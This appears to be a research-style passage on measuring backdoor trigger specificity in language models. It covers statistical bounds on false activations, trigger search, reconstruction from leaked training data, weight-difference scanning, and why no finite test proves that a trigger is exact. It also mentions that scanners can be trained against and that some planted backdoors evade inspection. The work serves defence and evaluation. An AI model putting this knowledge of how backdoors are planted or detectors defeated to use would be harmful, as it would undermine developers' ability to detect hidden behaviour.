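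A type of input is no longer held out once the developer acts on its test result. If synonyms also activate the backdoor and the developer adds them to the training data, the next test needs a different type. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, wrote down a complete method for finding triggers before inventing the test triggers. Some of those triggers later influenced which layers the method would scan, so Khilar created four more after settling that choice.

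### How many messages are enough

Suppose the model gives no French answers to 300 messages containing synonyms of the trigger. If its underlying false-activation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% the chance is 5%, so a rate above 1% is unlikely. A rate of 0.5% would still produce no activations in 22% of such tests.

In general, the 95% upper bound is the value of p for which

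(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is approximately 3/n, because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A single activation raises the bound by more than half.

| Messages tested | Upper bound with no activations | Upper bound with one activation |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

The row with 57 messages comes from a test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who evaluated models with a fixed reply on 114 prompts, half of them without the trigger. Most of the models had no false activations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. The *CTCC* fingerprint had no false activations on 200 natural conversations, which gives a bound of 1.5%, and none on 5,000 ordinary prompts, which gives a bound of 0.06%. The same rule applies to missed activations, so if the exact trigger works 300 times out of 300, it may still fail up to 1% of the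 time.

The bound assumes independent trials, and several answers to the same prompt are not independent. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a test with 48 held-out prompts and 25 answers to each, or 1,200 answers. If the French model gave no French answers in a test of this size, the 3/n bound would be 0.25%. But if some prompts always activate the behaviour and the rest never do, the test has only 48 independent trials, and the bound is 6%.

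Most cases lie between these extremes. With m questions, k answers to each, and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the effective number of trials is about

n_eff = m·k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

For ρ = 0.5, the 1,200 answers are equivalent to about 92 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 3%. Adding questions therefore usually tightens the bound more than adding answers to each question.

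Every kind of near-trigger also needs its own sample. To claim with 95% confidence that ten kinds all have activation rates below 1%, the developer can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.005. This requires about 530 messages of each kind with no activations.

Pooling the kinds would take less work but could hide one that sets off the backdoor when it shouldn't. In an example from outside backdoor research, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection on harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" and "override". One defence, SecAlign, wrongly flagged 3.3% to 6.7% of these texts in ordinary contexts, but 45% to 65% when they also contained security vocabulary. The developer should therefore report the result for the worst kind along with the average.

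### When the trigger is rare

Suppose a deployed model receives a million messages, and one in 10,000 contains the trigger. If the triggered rate is 100% and the false-activation rate is 0.3%, the backdoor activates 100 times on messages with the trigger and about 3,000 times on messages without it, so only about 3% of activations come from the trigger.

If π is the share of messages with the trigger, t the triggered rate and f the false-activation rate, the share of activations that come from the trigger is

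π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

The next table keeps π at one in 10,000 and t at 100%. Its last column gives the number of messages a test would need, with no activations, to support each false-activation rate as an upper bound.

| False-activation rate | False activations per million messages | Share of activations from the trigger | Messages needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
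| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 300,000 |

A test with 300 messages would often miss the problem in the top row, because at a true rate of 0.3% it has a 41% chance of producing no activations.

The rate f should reflect the mix of messages that users send. If one message in 1,000 contains a synonym of the trigger and 38% of those activate the behaviour, synonyms add 380 false activations per million messages. A test set with equal numbers of clean and near-trigger messages doesn't match this mix, but the developer can still estimate f by weighting the activation rate for each kind of message by how often users send it.

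### Temperature, training runs and judges

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. The model divides its scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable token. If the first token decides between French and English, temperature changes how often the model answers in French.

| French at temperature 1 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.5 |
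|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 40% | 0% | 31% | 43% |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 57% |

A near-trigger that produces French 40% of the time in normal use would pass a test at temperature zero. The developer should therefore test at the temperatures users will have and sample several answers to each question.

Repeated sampling doesn't show how much the result depends on the training run. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three Llama-3.1-8B models on the insecure-code task, changing only the random seed. They report false-activation rates of 10%, 10% and 86%. They don't mention the third figure in their discussion, and it may be a misprint. If it is correct, testing either of the other two models would have greatly underestimated the third model's rate. For a claim about a training method rather than one finished model, each training run counts as a single trial.

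A program can check whether an answer is in French. It can also compare the model's scores for French and English tokens before sampling, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* does. Comparing scores is more sensitive than counting French answers. A synonym that raises the probability of French from 0.01% to 1% will rarely produce a French answer, but it will clearly change the scores.

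Behaviours such as flattery have no simple check, so researchers often use another model to judge the answers. Suppose the judge flags 95% of real activations and wrongly flags 1% of normal answers. If the true false-activation rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, nearly all of it from normal answers wrongly flagged. Subtracting the baseline model's rate helps if the judge makes the same mistakes on both models. At such low rates, a person should also read every flagged answer and a sample of the others to look for activations the judge missed.

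### The Trigger Specificity Index

An unreviewed preprint posted in July 2026 proposes a measure for models with several triggers. It used a small code-writing model in which each trigger should make the model insert a particular line of code. The researchers presented trigger i and counted how often the line for trigger j appeared. These rates, R_ij, form a confusion matrix with the correct responses on its diagonal. The Trigger Specificity Index is

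TSI = (mean of R_ii) / (mean of R_ij for i ≠ j)

For three triggers in the form of code comments, the two means were 89.3% and 0.33%, giving an index of 268. For five triggers that changed the structure of the code, for example by renaming a variable, the means were 29.2% and 23.4%, giving an index of 1.25.

The first figure is less precise than it looks. With 200 prompts per trigger, a rate of 0.33% is four activations in 1,200 trials, and random variation in that count alone would allow an index anywhere from about 100 to nearly 1,000. The second figure is flawed because the five structural triggers shared three lines of code between them, so some correct responses were counted as confusion.

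The index also covers only the trained triggers. Models trained on a single comment responded to an ordinary-English paraphrase of it 14.5% to 22% of the time, but the confusion matrix has no column for the paraphrase.

The preprint's more informative test used models trained on only one structural trigger. A model trained on renamed variables responded 58% of the time to its own trigger and 42% to 50% of the time to four structural changes it had never seen. The researchers call a model trained on renamed functions an exception because it rarely responded to other triggers. But it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time in the same test, so it may have failed to learn the behaviour.

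### Searching for activating inputs

These tests all depend on someone thinking of the right near-triggers. A search can find activating inputs that nobody would have guessed.

The simplest search tries many single tokens. Hughes and colleagues tested a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on models trained to stop refusing requests or to change the sentiment of their answers. Most of the models trained to stop refusing still refused without the trigger, so they would have passed a test on clean inputs. The planted trigger usually had a high triggered rate, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle.

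For longer triggers, researchers use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try. Hughes and colleagues tested a common method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), and a variant of it. Both found other text that produced the behaviour, so neither ever recovered the planted trigger. A third method, which measures how sharply a token affects the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

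When testing specificity, finding text other than the planted phrase can be a success, even though it would be a failure if the aim were to identify that phrase. If the text activates the trained model but not the baseline, the trigger is broader than intended.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, especially for a narrow trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several existing search methods could often recover the one-token trigger "mb" but did much worse on "Tell me seriously". Raghuram and colleagues had suggested that this happens because a search that builds a phrase one word at a time gets little signal from the first correct word. Their models responded only weakly to "seriously" alone.

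### Reconstructing triggers from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal parts of its training data. They give it only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their activating examples, including the trigger. Next, a program collects pieces of text that recur in the output and scores each candidate x by

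L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

averaged over a few test prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score means that x behaves like a trigger. L_attn is low when the rest of the prompt pays little attention to x, L_ent is low when x makes the next words more predictable, and L_div is low when x makes the model's normal answer improbable. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

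The researchers tried this on 41 models that should repeat a fixed sentence after the word "DEPLOYMENT" enclosed in vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them. In three of the five failures, it returned part of the fixed sentence instead of the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of candidates. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code.

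None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm. By the same calculation as before, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Many of the triggers the scanner found were fragments of the actual trigger. "MENT" with the closing bar worked on all 24 test questions in one Llama model, and "PLOYMENT" with the closing bar worked on 23 of 24 in another. Two other Llama models responded every time to strings that had little in common with the trigger except the opening bar. One of these models had shown no false activations on its 57 clean prompts, and the other had shown one.

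Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token activated the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

Half of the training examples for the fixed-sentence task contained the trigger, which probably made it easy for the models to memorise. A backdoor learned from a few dozen examples among thousands might leak less often. The researchers tested only fixed phrases, and they note that training against near misses could make a model respond to fewer variants of its trigger. Partial reconstructions would then be less useful to a tester.

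### Reading triggers from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It compares the model's weights with those of a trusted model from the same base and asks which token the difference affects most. If ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x_k is the vector that normally represents token k at that layer, the size of the effect is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x_k‖

averaged over the matrices that read the token. Ranking tokens by σ alone works badly because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the values of σ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of the effect across ordinary fine-tuned models, and ranks tokens by

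z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Each token keeps its highest value from the early layers, and the method returns the highest-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

The test models answered questions about capital cities, but agreed with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". Their training also included decoys that shared a word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by correct answers. These decoys are non-activating examples, so the method had to distinguish the trigger from similar phrases. It identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two families, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but Khilar doesn't count these because they had learned the main task poorly.

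Khilar also tested what happens when part of the trigger is missing, by deleting the recovered token from each prompt for six backdoors that had worked every time. The behaviour then occurred 0% of the time in four models, 7% in one and 23% in another. The 7% may be ordinary error, since these models also got about 12% of untriggered questions wrong. In the model with the 23% rate, the rest of "Violet ledger:" seems to have kept some effect without "ledger".

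The method identifies a token that training affected differently from others, but not necessarily everything that activates the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the backdoor didn't depend on the changes the method had detected. The models in the main results have at most 0.5 billion parameters, and all of them learned the same artificial task. Khilar also shows that someone who knows the method can train a model to defeat it.

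### Why no finite test can prove that a trigger is exact

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take about four years, and trying every sequence of five would take about ten billion years. A model may also respond differently to the same sequence in another position or another conversation.

The 3/n bound applies only to messages drawn in the same way as the test messages, so it can't make up for leaving other inputs untested. After 3,000 ordinary questions without a French answer, the developer can expect fewer than one in 1,000 similar questions to get one. But a phrase with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the sample could still activate the behaviour every time.

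Even correct answers on every test message don't establish which rule the model learned. Testing all eight combinations of "quiet", "copper" and "harbour" would distinguish between the 64 rules that fitted the first training set, but it would not exclude a rule that also responds to "silver lantern". However many messages the developer adds, some rule gives the right answer on all of them and the wrong answer on a message that wasn't tested.

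A proof would therefore have to come from the weights and cover every possible input. Khilar summarises cryptographic results showing that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights would detect. Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors learned from examples are different, because an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any rule that training can produce. Even so, reconstructing one activating phrase would not rule out a second.
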